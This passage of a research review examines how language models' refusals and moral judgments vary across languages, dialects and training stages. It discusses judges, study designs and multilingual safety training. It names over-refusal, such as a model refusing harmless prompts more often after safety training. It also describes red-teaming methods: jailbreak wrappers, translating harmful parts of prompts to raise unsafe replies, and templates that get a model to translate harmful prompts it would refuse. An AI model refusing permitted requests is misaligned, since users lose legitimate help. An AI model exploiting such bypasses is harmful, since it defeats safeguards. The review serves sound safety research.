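Twenty attempts cannot prove that the variance is zero. A model that refuses 86% of the time would refuse 20 times in a row in about one of every 20 tests. The post does not give the sampling temperature, and a low setting would make identical decisions less surprising. It also does not report any rewordings, so a single phrase in the Hindi translation may have triggered the refusals. If so, the model could have high rewording variance in Hindi even though it refused this prompt every time.

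Arabic prompts generally lowered the scores for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion and raised those for religion. The direction of these shifts was broadly similar across models. Scores for democracy, free speech and gender equality changed less. The two larger models varied more between languages than the two smaller ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The tester warns that the translations may not match exactly and that the results don't prove that a model has a separate, coherent set of values for each language.

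### Moral judgments in six languages

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) found large differences between languages in how well models match human moral judgments. They tested 13 open models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models reasoned step by step about a dilemma and then judged whether an action was permissible.

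In one of the four datasets, speakers of each language judged dilemmas in that language, so a higher score in English can't be explained by English speakers having supplied all the reference answers. On this dataset, Farid and colleagues found a weighted F1, a measure of correct classification that runs from 0 to 1, of 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. But on a dataset with answers from Chinese annotators, the models did best in Russian, at 0.51, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind.

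A low score could mean that a model's judgments are erratic or consistently different from people's. The Hindi score of 0.32 fits consistent error somewhat better. If each of two possible answers is right half the time, random guessing scores about 0.5, while always giving the same answer scores about 0.33. The Hindi score therefore resembles the one-sided default described earlier. But the answers may not be evenly balanced, and replies that the researchers could not use would also lower the score. Repeating each Hindi dilemma would distinguish these explanations.

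The models' stated reasons differed less across languages than their verdicts did. Farid and colleagues had another model classify the ethical theory behind explanations from Qwen 3.5 27B, the best performer. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, was the most common theory in every language except Hindi, where duty-based reasoning led.

The shifts did not bring models reliably closer to local values. Farid and colleagues checked whether the human annotators' moral values predicted the models' choices on the dilemmas with native answers. Concern for care did not predict them in any of the six languages, and none of the values tested predicted them in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi.

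### Results that point to little difference

Some tests show almost no change between languages. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a questionnaire of 40 short statements in English and in a validated Chinese translation. The answers yield scores for ten basic values, such as security, tradition and self-direction. The English and Chinese scores correlated at 0.954 or higher for every model, and at 0.991 for Claude 4 Sonnet and Kimi K2.

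This is good evidence that a model's broad priorities can survive a change of language. But Chinese is one of the best-covered languages after English, so the result may not extend to Hindi or Hausa. The scores can also change somewhat while remaining highly correlated. If the ten value scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and switching to Chinese adds independent changes with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the correlation is still about 0.96.

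A model that ranks its values alike in English and Chinese questionnaires could still give different advice in the two languages. Huang and colleagues also gave the models 3,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit, in English only, and the values behind the models' choices had an average correlation of just 0.32 with their questionnaire answers. Anthropic's axes differ from both measures, since a model can value honesty equally in Hindi and Russian but deliver criticism more gently in Hindi.

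An older study found little sign that low-resource languages fare worse. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4, in 107 languages. In each scenario, a self-driving car with failed brakes had to spare one of two groups, such as a boy or an elderly man. The study compared the models' preferences with human preferences from an earlier online experiment that collected about 40 million responses.

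Jin and colleagues found that the models' agreement with human preferences varied between languages but was fairly similar for major and minor ones, with no strong evidence of inequality. However, few of the models matched human preferences well in any language, so the scores are similar partly because they are low in both groups. A model can also have the same agreement score in two languages while making different choices in each.

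The method would have hidden some kinds of failure. To prevent refusals, the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer, ending with words to the effect that the car should save one group. A model that would otherwise have refused only in Hindi, as Sonnet 4.6 did, might have seemed to behave the same in every language. The researchers also set the temperature to zero, so the study cannot show whether choices were less repeatable in low-resource languages.

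### Which differences are wanted

A steady difference is a failure of alignment only if the model should behave the same way in both languages. Languages have different conversational norms, and Anthropic says it is unsure how much of the variation it found is desirable. Claude's constitution, the document that sets out its intended values, does not specify how those values should vary by language.

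hilaryan (2026), in *One Model, Many Personalities*, a product manager who works on multilingual AI, argues that warmth in Hindi and deference in Arabic may partly reflect real norms. On this view, imposing the rigor of Claude's English replies on every language would be a bias too. But hilaryan also expects some of the differences to be accidents of which texts developers happened to collect, and wants people who live in each market to help decide which to keep.

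Some evidence weighs against treating the differences as cultural adaptation. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compared Claude's replies to identical prompts in six languages. The replies varied systematically in length and vocabulary, but they rarely drew on local customs or institutions and read like translations of English templates. A model can therefore change its tone between languages without adapting its advice to its users' lives.

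Whether a difference is welcome also depends on what changes. A gentler tone may suit many Hindi speakers, but they still need to hear that a business plan has a serious flaw. When values are in dispute, even speakers of the same language want different things. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India and found that preferences for traditional or secular replies varied widely within each country. A model that always leaned toward tradition in Hindi would suit some of its Indian users and disappoint others.

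## Whether thin post-training data is the cause

Thin post-training data can explain erratic behavior only if four things are true:

1. Models' decisions vary more in underrepresented contexts.
2. The variation comes from the models and not from errors in translation or scoring.
3. Weak command of the language does not account for it.
4. Post-training steadies behavior less where its data is thin, or makes it less steady there.

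Evidence that decisions vary more is still limited. For refusals, the main evidence is the higher response entropy that Zhang, Patel and colleagues found in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili. Value surveys in Spanish and French showed no general loss of consistency.

### Errors by automated judges

Changing the judge can almost triple a model's apparent failure rate. In a pilot, Zhou and colleagues had two language models score the same 2,376 replies from Google's Gemini. One judge found usable harmful content in 6.4% of the replies and the other in 17.4%. The second judge flagged 147 of the 152 replies that the first had flagged, and 266 others, so the difference probably came from their thresholds rather than from random mistakes.

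The choice of judge mattered less for comparisons between prompts. Translating the harmful part of a prompt into Chinese raised the share of prompts with an unsafe reply by 11.5 percentage points according to one judge and 9.9 according to the other. The judges agreed with each other much more on refusals (kappa 0.96) than on unsafe content (0.47). In the main study, two people labeled 185 replies to prompts in mixtures of English, Chinese and Spanish. The judges' agreement with these labels was 0.92 and 0.95 for refusals but 0.78 and 0.76 for unsafe content.

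A difference in thresholds can still distort measurements of spread. The average within-prompt variance cannot exceed 0.06 when 6.4% of replies are unsafe, but it can reach 0.14 when 17.4% are. If a judge were stricter in one language than in another, that alone could make a model seem more than twice as erratic in one of them.

Language models appear to be less dependable judges in languages with little data. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used them as judges in multilingual research. It cites a study of 25 languages in which judges' verdicts were only weakly consistent (an average kappa of about 0.3) and least consistent in low-resource languages. Eight of the 33 papers did not compare their judges with human or reference labels, including three that judged text in low-resource languages. Another paper describes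 a judge built for five languages but checked against human ratings only in English.

Some judges do better. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) found more than 92% agreement on average between a judge and human labels on 1,280 samples in ten languages. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) found that its judge matched native speakers better when labelling replies as safe or unsafe than when giving graded scores.

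Even 92% agreement may be too low to measure spread. If the remaining 8% were all random errors by the judge, the judge would record conflicting decisions for 57% of the prompts that a model refused ten times out of ten.

Translation errors, by contrast, repeat every time a researcher sends the same prompt. Zhang, Patel and colleagues' checks suggest that bad translations explain few of the steady gaps between languages, though the effect of bad translations on entropy is unknown. Professional translation doesn't entirely remove the problem. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) used human-translated questions from the European Values Study, a long-running survey. The published files paired some English questions with the wrong Portuguese text, so the researchers had to match the translations again before testing any models.

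### When a model barely knows the language

A model that can hardly write a language may look perfectly safe and stable in it. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) gave 500 harmful Hausa prompts to Qwen 2.5 7B. Their judge labeled each reply as safe or unsafe, and every reply counted as a refusal. But the judge rated 96.2% of these refusals as low in quality, and the researchers saw that the model often hadn't engaged with the prompt. On harmless prompts, the model scored only 0.26 out of 1 for helpfulness.

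At a refusal rate of 100%, the variance is zero, so a study of repeated answers would have found perfect consistency. The result also depends on the scoring rule, because Aziz and colleagues' judge counted garbled replies from the same model as failures to refuse.

Comparing Yoruba with Nigerian Pidgin, which takes most of its vocabulary from English, helps to separate language ability from alignment. If models understand the prompts, those that refuse more often should produce less harm. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that the correlation between models' refusal rates and the success rates of attacks was −0.84 in English, −0.97 in Pidgin and only −0.41 in Yoruba. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Aya 101 never refused a Yoruba prompt, but measured harm in Yoruba was often low because models understood the language poorly.

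Pidgin presumably also has few post-training examples, yet refusals predicted safety as well in Pidgin as in English. Poor comprehension therefore seems a better explanation for the Yoruba result than a lack of alignment data. However, the correlations compare models' averages and do not measure how repeatable any model's decisions were.

Harmless prompts give similar evidence. In *TukaBench* (2026), a safety test for African languages, models' refusal and answer rates on harmless prompts did not clearly differ between English and the African languages. But the models gave more off-target answers in the African languages, even though the prompts weren't meant to mislead them.

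Models are trained on little general text and few alignment examples in languages such as Hausa and Yoruba, so erratic behavior in those languages could come from either shortage. A clearer test would use contexts that are common in a model's general training text but rare in its alignment data.

### Dialects and identities within English

English dialects are a partial test of whether thin post-training data is the cause. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in Standard American English. Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. To measure how much the ratings varied, the researchers repeated each one five times and calculated how often a model gave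 the same score.

All three models were less self-consistent in African American English. For DeepSeek-V3, self-consistency ranged from 0.53 to 0.71 across the traits in Standard American English and from 0.37 to 0.56 in African American English. Llama was inconsistent in both dialects, but its self-consistency on the trait of determination still fell from 0.21 to 0.05.

A shifted average does not seem to explain these drops. When DeepSeek-V3 rated the tweets side by side, its average intelligence rating was 2.89 for Standard American English and 2.30 for African American English. The largest possible variance is 4.0 at the first average and 3.5 at the second. DeepSeek's intelligence ratings could therefore vary slightly less in African American English, but their self-consistency fell from 0.71 to 0.56. For Llama's determination ratings, the largest possible variance was almost the same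 in both dialects. A shift may contribute for other traits, such as stupidity, where DeepSeek's average rating rose from 1.96 to 2.81 and the largest possible variance rose from 2.9 to 4.0.

This is the best evidence that instability can occur without a change of language. It doesn't isolate the effect of alignment data, because the models may understand the dialect less well, and some tweets also contain unusual spellings such as "nite nite". All three models had been through post-training, so the instability might have existed before post-training. The task is also odd, because a short tweet gives little basis for rating anyone's intelligence or determination.

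Refusals differed much less between the dialects. When shown the tweets one at a time, Llama refused to rate 42% of those in African American English and 39% of the others. Once it had refused a tweet, it was more likely to refuse that tweet again. The other two models almost never refused.

Other evidence from within English concerns averages or differences between conditions. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found 706 sentence openings with mixed results. For example, models completed some of them when the prompt described the user as White or gave no explicit identity, but evaded the same text when the prompt explicitly placed the user in a marginalized group. This resembles a difference between languages, because a model could make the same distinction every time. Larsen's unstable decisions on copyright would be a closer match if copyright is a thinly covered topic.

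### What changes after post-training

Researchers have to compare models before and after post-training to find out whether it causes uneven stability. Labat and colleagues tested more than 30 open models, including many before-and-after pairs, in Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. All the models answered ten questions about values, and the seven most consistent answered 14 more. Each question had five options, on a scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement or a similar one.

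The researchers put the options in all 120 possible orders, labeled them with letters or numbers, and ended the prompt in three slightly different ways. That made 720 versions of each question in each language. They took the model's most probable option as its answer, so there was no sampling variance.

They measured the entropy of each model's answers over all the versions, which can be at most 2.32 bits with five options. They also calculated how much of this uncertainty disappears once the language is known:

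I(R; L) = H(R) − H(R | L)

Here R is the answer, L is the language, and H(R | L) is the average entropy within a language. The formula splits the total entropy into a part due to language and a part that remains within languages. The table shows both parts for four models, using the ten questions that every model answered.

| Model | Stage | Total entropy (bits) | Due to language | Within languages |
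|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Before post-training | 2.28 | 0.02 | 2.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | After | 1.50 | 0.24 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Before | 2.18 | 0.05 | 2.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | After | 1.84 | 0.32 | 1.52 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Before | 2.07 | 0.07 | 2.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | After | 1.59 | 0.38 | 1.21 |
| Mistral Nemo | Before | 2.21 | 0.05 | 2.16 |
| Mistral Nemo | After | 1.93 | 0.24 | 1.69 |

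After post-training, the models were steadier within each language but differed more between languages. For Llama 3.1 70B, language accounted for less than 1% of the entropy before post-training and 16% after it. Four other Llama and Qwen pairs changed in the same directions. However, the entropy of Gemma 2 27B barely changed, from 2.32 to 2.30 bits.

Among post-trained models, the largest were generally the most consistent. Before post-training, however, the 70-billion-parameter Llama had higher entropy than the 8-billion one, so size alone did not make models consistent.

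Part of the improvement may come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. The order of the options accounted for 0.93 bits of Llama 3.1 70B's entropy before post-training and 0.20 bits afterwards. A model that picks options largely by their position is hardly expressing a view, stable or unstable. The differences between languages might have existed before post-training but been hidden by this sensitivity to order.

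Consistency also depended on the question. All seven of the most consistent models disagreed in all eight languages with the statement that men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. But Llama 3.1 70B's most common answer on whether work should always come before spare time was agreement in two languages, a neutral answer in three and disagreement in three. Answers also differed between languages on whether people have a duty to have children or to care for an ill parent.

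Labat and colleagues suggest that post-training may affect some values more than others because its guidelines emphasize preventing harm and discrimination. That fits the idea that behavior is steadier where alignment data is plentiful. But they did not measure how much data covered each topic, and their breakdown by question includes only post-trained models, so the difference could come from pretraining. Text on the web may already lean one way on sexist hiring and be more divided about work and leisure.

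Their results therefore make it unlikely that post-training generally adds instability. It more often seems to reduce variation while leaving or creating steady differences between languages. The results don't show whether it reduces variation less where its data is thin, because all eight languages are European and relatively well covered, and the published entropies combine them.

### Why training helps some languages more

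An early study, *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024), found that alignment training widened the gap between high- and low-resource languages. The researchers first tested GPT-4 with harmful prompts. In each of nine high-resource languages, at most 2% of the replies relevant to the prompt were harmful, compared with 25% to 38% in each low-resource language.

To look for the cause, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on safety data they had translated into several languages in equal amounts. They also tested the pretrained model and Meta's own chat version. The table gives the share of relevant replies that were harmful, averaged over five high-resource languages (including English and Chinese) and over five low-resource ones (including Hausa, Igbo and Urdu).

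| Version of Llama 2 7B | High-resource | Low-resource | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on translated data | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 |

Shen and colleagues trained two of the versions themselves on balanced data, so unequal numbers of examples can't explain the gap in those two. Fine-tuning on a single low-resource language did not help. Their reward model, which should score harmless replies above harmful ones, was right 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% in low-resource ones, which is about chance. Reinforcement learning with such rewards could hardly improve behavior in those languages.

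They concluded that the bottleneck is pretraining, meaning that a model that has seen little Hausa cannot learn much from Hausa safety examples. To test this, they applied the same fine-tuning to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on multilingual text. The harmful rate fell by 2.4 points in both low-resource languages (from 70.6% to 68.2%) and high-resource ones. This is weak evidence for the bottleneck, because the extra pretraining left the gap between them at 13.2 points.

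Translation quality is another possible cause. Shen and colleagues translated the training data by machine, and the translations were probably worse in Kamba than in Spanish. The same number of examples can therefore provide less useful instruction in Kamba.

The harmful rate also leaves out irrelevant replies. Meta's chat version gave relevant replies 90.8% of the time in high-resource languages and 36.8% in low-resource ones. Multiplying these averages by the harmful rates suggests that roughly 32% of all its replies were harmful in high-resource languages and 21% in low-resource ones. By that measure, the chat version gave harmful replies more often in high-resource languages. Much of the gap in the table therefore depends on excluding irrelevant replies, which helps separate a model's tendency to comply with harmful requests from its ability to answer them.

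A more recent experiment isolated the effect of English-only safety examples. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) fine-tuned two copies of the pretrained Qwen3 8B on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. They added 20,000 English safety examples to one copy's training data and 20,000 ordinary instructions in several languages to the other's.

They then gave both copies harmless prompts that look sensitive, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), and a judge compared the two replies for helpfulness. They measured the helpfulness lost to safety training in each language by how often the judge preferred the copy without that training, with 50% meaning no overall preference. They also estimated this loss for the released Qwen3 32B by comparing it with a version that had its refusal direction removed.

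| Language | Safety cost, English-only safety data | Safety cost, released Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57.9% | 57.4% |
| Chinese | 41.5% | 55.6% |
| Vietnamese | 43.8% | 47.0% |
| Arabic | 41.4% | 44.1% |
| Thai | 39.5% | 45.0% |

English safety examples made the model less helpful on these prompts in English but not in the other four languages. The two copies differed only in those 20,000 examples, so this is good causal evidence that safety training can affect behavior differently in a language it doesn't cover. The Chinese results are also suggestive. Without Chinese safety examples, the model behaved in Chinese much as it did in Arabic and Thai, but the released model behaved in Chinese much as it did in English. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to intensive alignment training in Chinese, which is plausible but hard to check because the developer has not published its safety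 data.

Other released models showed the reverse pattern. The average safety cost outside English was 19.3 points higher than in English for Gemma 3 27B and 10.9 points higher for Qwen 2.5 72B. Restricting the comparison to replies of similar length reduced these differences to 13.3 and 8.0 points. Thin post-training coverage therefore doesn't shift behavior in one predictable direction. Scoring errors probably don't explain the differences, since the judge agreed with native speakers about equally well in English, Korean and Chinese (kappa 0.66, 0.63 and 0.65).

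This study and the one by Shen and colleagues both measured averages. Their results support the claim that post-training shifts behavior unevenly across languages, but they don't show whether it makes decisions more stable in some languages than in others. Anthropic's suggestion that training for consistent values works better in languages with abundant data is also untested.

### An experiment that would isolate the cause

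Zhou and colleagues treat thin pretraining data and thin safety data as separate possible causes of differences between languages and call for controlled comparisons of the two. Such a comparison could extend Yoon and colleagues' design with repeated answers and several training runs.

The "before" version should be able to follow instructions but have no safety training. A purely pretrained model is a poor baseline because it often cannot hold a coherent conversation. The "after" version would receive the same instruction data plus safety examples.

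Researchers could test this with two languages that the model knows roughly equally well, such as French and Italian, so that differences in language ability don't confuse the result. In half of the training runs, French would get many safety examples and Italian very few. The other half would do the reverse. If alignment is less stable in whichever language got few examples, the thin data is the cause. If it is less stable in Italian in both halves, something about the language or the prompts is responsible.

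Let V be the average variance between repeated answers to the same prompt. The effect of thin data is then a difference in differences:

D = (V_thin, after − V_thin, before) − (V_well, after − V_well, before)

A positive D means that post-training reduced variation less, or increased it more, where its data was thin. The following numbers are invented.

| Context | Stage | Refusal rate for harmful prompts | Within-prompt variance | Kappa |
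|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, well covered | Before | 30% | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| French, well covered | After | 95% | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Italian, thinly covered | Before | 25% | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Italian, thinly covered | After | 60% | 0.14 | 0.42 |

D = (0.14 − 0.17) − (0.02 − 0.18) = 0.13

In this example, safety training made the model more stable in both languages, but it reduced the variance by 0.16 in French and only 0.03 in Italian. If the Italian variance had instead risen to 0.20, D would be 0.19, and safety training would have made the model less stable in Italian.

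The refusal rate also rose less in Italian, which leaves more room for variance, so the researchers should make the same calculation for kappa, which allows for the refusal rate. The difference is (0.42 − 0.09) − (0.58 − 0.14) = −0.11, so repeatability still improved less in Italian. A shifted average would not fully explain this, though it might have if kappa had risen equally in both languages.

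Comparing before and after also removes some scoring error. Suppose a judge mislabels a share *e* of replies at random. For a prompt with refusal probability *p*, the measured variance is

*e*(1 − *e*) + (1 − 2*e*)² × *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is false variance that the judge adds. If the judge's error rate *e* is the same before and after safety training, this term cancels when researchers subtract one stage's variance from the other's. The factor (1 − 2*e*)² remains and makes real changes look smaller, by about 12% when *e* is 3%. The first term doesn't cancel if the error rate changes, for instance because the model's replies become more fluent. Researchers should therefore have people check replies from both stages.

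Several training runs are necessary because a single run may be unusual. Suppose five runs with different seeds give values for D of 0.13, 0.02, 0.20, −0.05 and 0.10. Someone who had trained only the first model would have reported a clear effect, but the average across all five is 0.08 with a standard error of 0.04, which is too uncertain to rule out zero with so few runs.

Researchers could then repeat the experiment in Hausa, with the same number of safety examples as in the thinly covered Italian runs. A much larger D in Hausa would suggest that weak language ability makes thin safety data more damaging. The testing itself would be affordable, because each arrangement of the data would require 120,000 replies (200 prompts, 30 answers per prompt, two languages, two stages and five runs), compared with the roughly 1.9 million that Zhang, Patel and colleagues collected.

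## What added data can and cannot fix

Researchers have shown that added training data can change a model's average behavior in an underrepresented context and bring it closer to the model's behavior in other languages. They have not shown that added data makes a model's repeated answers to the same prompt more alike, because they usually collect only one answer per prompt when they test the updated model. In most of this research, "consistency" means agreement between languages, so higher consistency is little evidence that a model's answers to the same prompt vary less.

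### Building examples from templates

The most direct repair is to add examples in the target language. Native speakers who can write harmful prompts are slow and costly to recruit, though, and language models often refuse to translate such prompts. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, avoid both problems by using templates. Their dataset, MSAFETEMP, has training prompts in 44 languages and test prompts in 60. They built it in four steps:

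1. A language model finds the words that make an English prompt harmful and replaces them with labeled blanks, such as one for an illicit substance.
2. The model translates the template, which it has no reason to refuse because the harmful words are gone. It also writes two paraphrases in each language.
3. The model fills the blanks in the target language with harmful terms, with harmless terms, or with local groups, events and institutions from a list made for that language.
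4. A second model checks the templates and the finished prompts, and rejects those that read badly or have lost the intended meaning.

The harmless versions are meant to stop a model from learning to refuse anything phrased like a harmful request. Safety experts fluent in 11 of the languages agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, so some refusals counted as excessive in the tests may be reasonable.

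Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned several open models on refusals, helpful answers and general instructions, then applied direct preference optimization to pairs of each model's own answers. The table shows averages over the 60 test languages before and after both stages, plus scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

| Model | Unsafe replies to harmful prompts | Harmless prompts refused | Mathematics score |
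|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 68.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 76.2 |

The training lowered Olmo's average rate of unsafe replies and also reduced differences between languages. The rate in English fell from 1.3% to 0.3%, while the gap between English and the overall average shrank from about 20 percentage points to less than 3.

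Training made Apertus and Llama better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, but not Olmo. The measure of this ability, *d*′, rose from 2.5 to 3.7 for Apertus and from 2.7 to 3.7 for Llama, but stayed at 2.7 for Olmo. These values are rough because they count every reply that wasn't unsafe as a refusal. Olmo instead became more likely to refuse in general. In English, it refused about 10% of harmless prompts both before and after training. For Olmo, training therefore closed one gap between languages and opened another, since it now refuses harmless prompts about twice as often across the test languages as in English.

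Local terms exposed failures that translation alone missed. Neuwinger and colleagues tested two models in twelve languages, filling the same templates with either generic harmful terms or local ones. The two versions produced unsafe replies about equally often, but of the requests that failed in at least one version, fewer than half failed in both. Of the failures that appeared in only one version, about 45% appeared only with the local terms. A developer who tests only translated prompts could estimate the failure rate correctly and still overlook the requests that fail only with local terms.

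### Effects on rewording and sampling variance

Neuwinger and colleagues' results also suggest that training reduced the effect of one kind of rewording. They placed each of 200 harmful requests in ten jailbreak wrappers, which are surrounding texts designed to get a model to comply. Before this training, Llama gave an unsafe reply to 20.0% of the requests in the first wrapper, but 60.0% of the requests got an unsafe reply in at least one of the ten. The average rate of unsafe replies across all ten was 19.2%. These figures imply that the variance in unsafe replies across wrappers averaged at least 0.04 per request.

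On a larger set of wrapped prompts, Llama's rate of unsafe replies fell from 24.6% to 0.5% after training. At an average of 0.5%, the variance between wrappers can't exceed 0.005, so Llama's decisions depended much less on the wrapper than before. The lower average alone could explain this change.

The evidence on ordinary paraphrases comes only from models without this training. Paraphrasing raised the rate of unsafe replies in all seven models when the prompts were long and adversarial, but generally not when they were short and direct.

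All of these tests used a temperature of 0, so they do not show whether sampling variance fell. The preference stage of training should reduce it, though. Neuwinger and colleagues drew three answers to each harmful prompt at a temperature of 0.8, kept only the prompts that the model had both refused and complied with, and trained the model to prefer its own refusals. Three answers conflict 75% of the time if the model refuses a prompt with probability 0.5, but only 6% of the time if it refuses with probability 0.98. The procedure mostly selects prompts near the boundary between refusing and complying, where sampling variance is highest.

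The claim that this step makes decisions more repeatable is an inference. A simple check would be to draw three answers again after training and count the conflicts in each language.

### Choosing which languages to train

Developers can't collect safety data in every language, so they need to know how far data in one language helps in others. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) studied this in 12 European languages in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They paired a refusal with a harmful answer for each of 2,889 harmful prompts per language. They used these pairs to train two Llama models, whose refusal behavior other developers had largely removed, to prefer the refusals.

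The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that received a harmful reply. The higher-resource group is English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The lower-resource group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training languages | Pairs | 8B, higher-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, higher-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
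| None | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six higher-resource | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Training on any of the language sets greatly lowered the average rate of harmful replies. For the 70-billion-parameter model, training on all 12 languages also nearly eliminated the gap between the two groups. That model gave harmful replies to 19.8% of the Slovenian prompts after training on English data alone, but to only 1.5% after training on all 12 languages. The sets also differ in size, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of more languages from the effect of more examples.

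For the 8-billion-parameter model, English data alone gave better results in the lower-resource languages than data in all 12 languages. Part of the reason may be that the smaller model often stopped replying in the user's language, and a refusal in English counts as safe even if the user can't read it. After English-only training, the share of replies in the right language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian.

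The smaller model also lost more fluency and correctness in lower-resource languages than in higher-resource ones. Its replies in the lower-resource languages were better when the researchers translated the request into English and translated the reply back. The larger model almost always replied in the user's language.

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the smaller model on one language at a time and found good transfer between some related languages. After training on Portuguese, 2.1% of the model's replies in Spanish were harmful, and after training on Spanish, 1.9% of its replies in Portuguese were.

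But relatedness was not enough for Latvian and Lithuanian, the two Baltic languages in the study:

| Training language | Harmful replies in Latvian | Harmful replies in Lithuanian |
|---|---|---|
| Latvian | 8.1% | 18.0% |
| Lithuanian | 13.8% | 5.0% |
| English | 6.2% | 3.4% |

In both languages, training on English examples worked better than training on examples in that language. How well the model handles the training language therefore seems to matter more than how closely that language is related to the target language, although the English examples may also have been better.

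The data in these experiments contained no harmless prompts, and the researchers did not test how often the trained models refused such prompts. They also reported average rates rather than how often a model changed its decision on the same prompt.

### Training for agreement between languages

Another approach trains the model to process translations of a prompt in similar ways, with answers only in English. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this by adding a term to the training loss, the quantity that training is designed to minimize.

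The model first processes a prompt in ten languages. From its activations at the end of each version, the method computes a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow, and scales every arrow to length 1. It then calculates the arrows' singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how strongly the arrows line up along a first shared direction, a second one, and so on. If all the arrows point the same way, only σ₁ is above zero. The added loss for the prompt is

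L = −log[exp(σ₁/τ) / Σⱼ exp(σⱼ/τ)]

where τ controls how strongly the loss enforces agreement. With two languages and an angle between the arrows whose cosine is *c*, the singular values are √(1 + *c*) and √(1 − *c*). At τ = 0.2, the loss is 0.69 when the arrows are at right angles (*c* = 0), 0.07 when *c* = 0.5, and almost zero when they point the same way. Reducing the loss pulls the versions together, while ordinary preference training on the English answers teaches the model what to do.

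The table gives the share of safe replies from Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Training | English | Swahili | Kurdish | Average of ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.3% | 6.1% | 12.2% | 59.6% |
| English preference training | 99.4% | 7.2% | 17.2% | 66.4% |
| The same, plus the added loss | 99.4% | 92.8% | 97.2% | 95.9% |

Bu and colleagues report that the added loss made alignment more stable and greatly reduced "variance", by which they mean the variance between the ten languages' average safety rates. The standard deviation of those rates fell from about 35 percentage points with English training alone to under 3. On individual prompts, the average share of language pairs with the same safe-or-unsafe verdict rose from 54% to 97%. This is strong evidence that safety differed less between languages on the tested prompts.

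Agreement between languages can also limit sampling variance, but only if the replies are random samples. Suppose a model answers a prompt safely with probability *p* in one language and *q* in another. If it samples one reply in each, the chance that they conflict is

*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first two terms are the sampling variances, and the third is the squared difference between the languages. With 97% agreement, the average sampling variance is at most about 0.015. But Bu and colleagues describe their evaluation as deterministic. If that applies to the tested models as well as the GPT-4o judge, the replies involved no random sampling and the limit does not apply.

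Some of the replies were safe because the model failed to understand the question. When asked in Swahili which country it would bomb, the trained model replied in English that the question seemed to be in Swahili and asked the user to rephrase it in English or another language. Bu and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about a language leads the model to block harmful requests in it.

When the researchers corrupted 30% of the translated sentences, the average safety rate was still 96.6%. The model may have learned a crude rule, such as refusing most prompts in certain languages, instead of responding to the shared meaning. That is an inference, but the published tests don't rule it out because the researchers didn't measure how often the model refused harmless requests.

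### When agreement is the wrong goal

Agreement across languages is a poor aim for questions where societies differ, such as how far an adult daughter should defer to her parents. If only the English examples have answers, a loss that pulls all languages together may spread the English view to the others. Bu and colleagues tested safety, not contested values, so this effect is also an inference.

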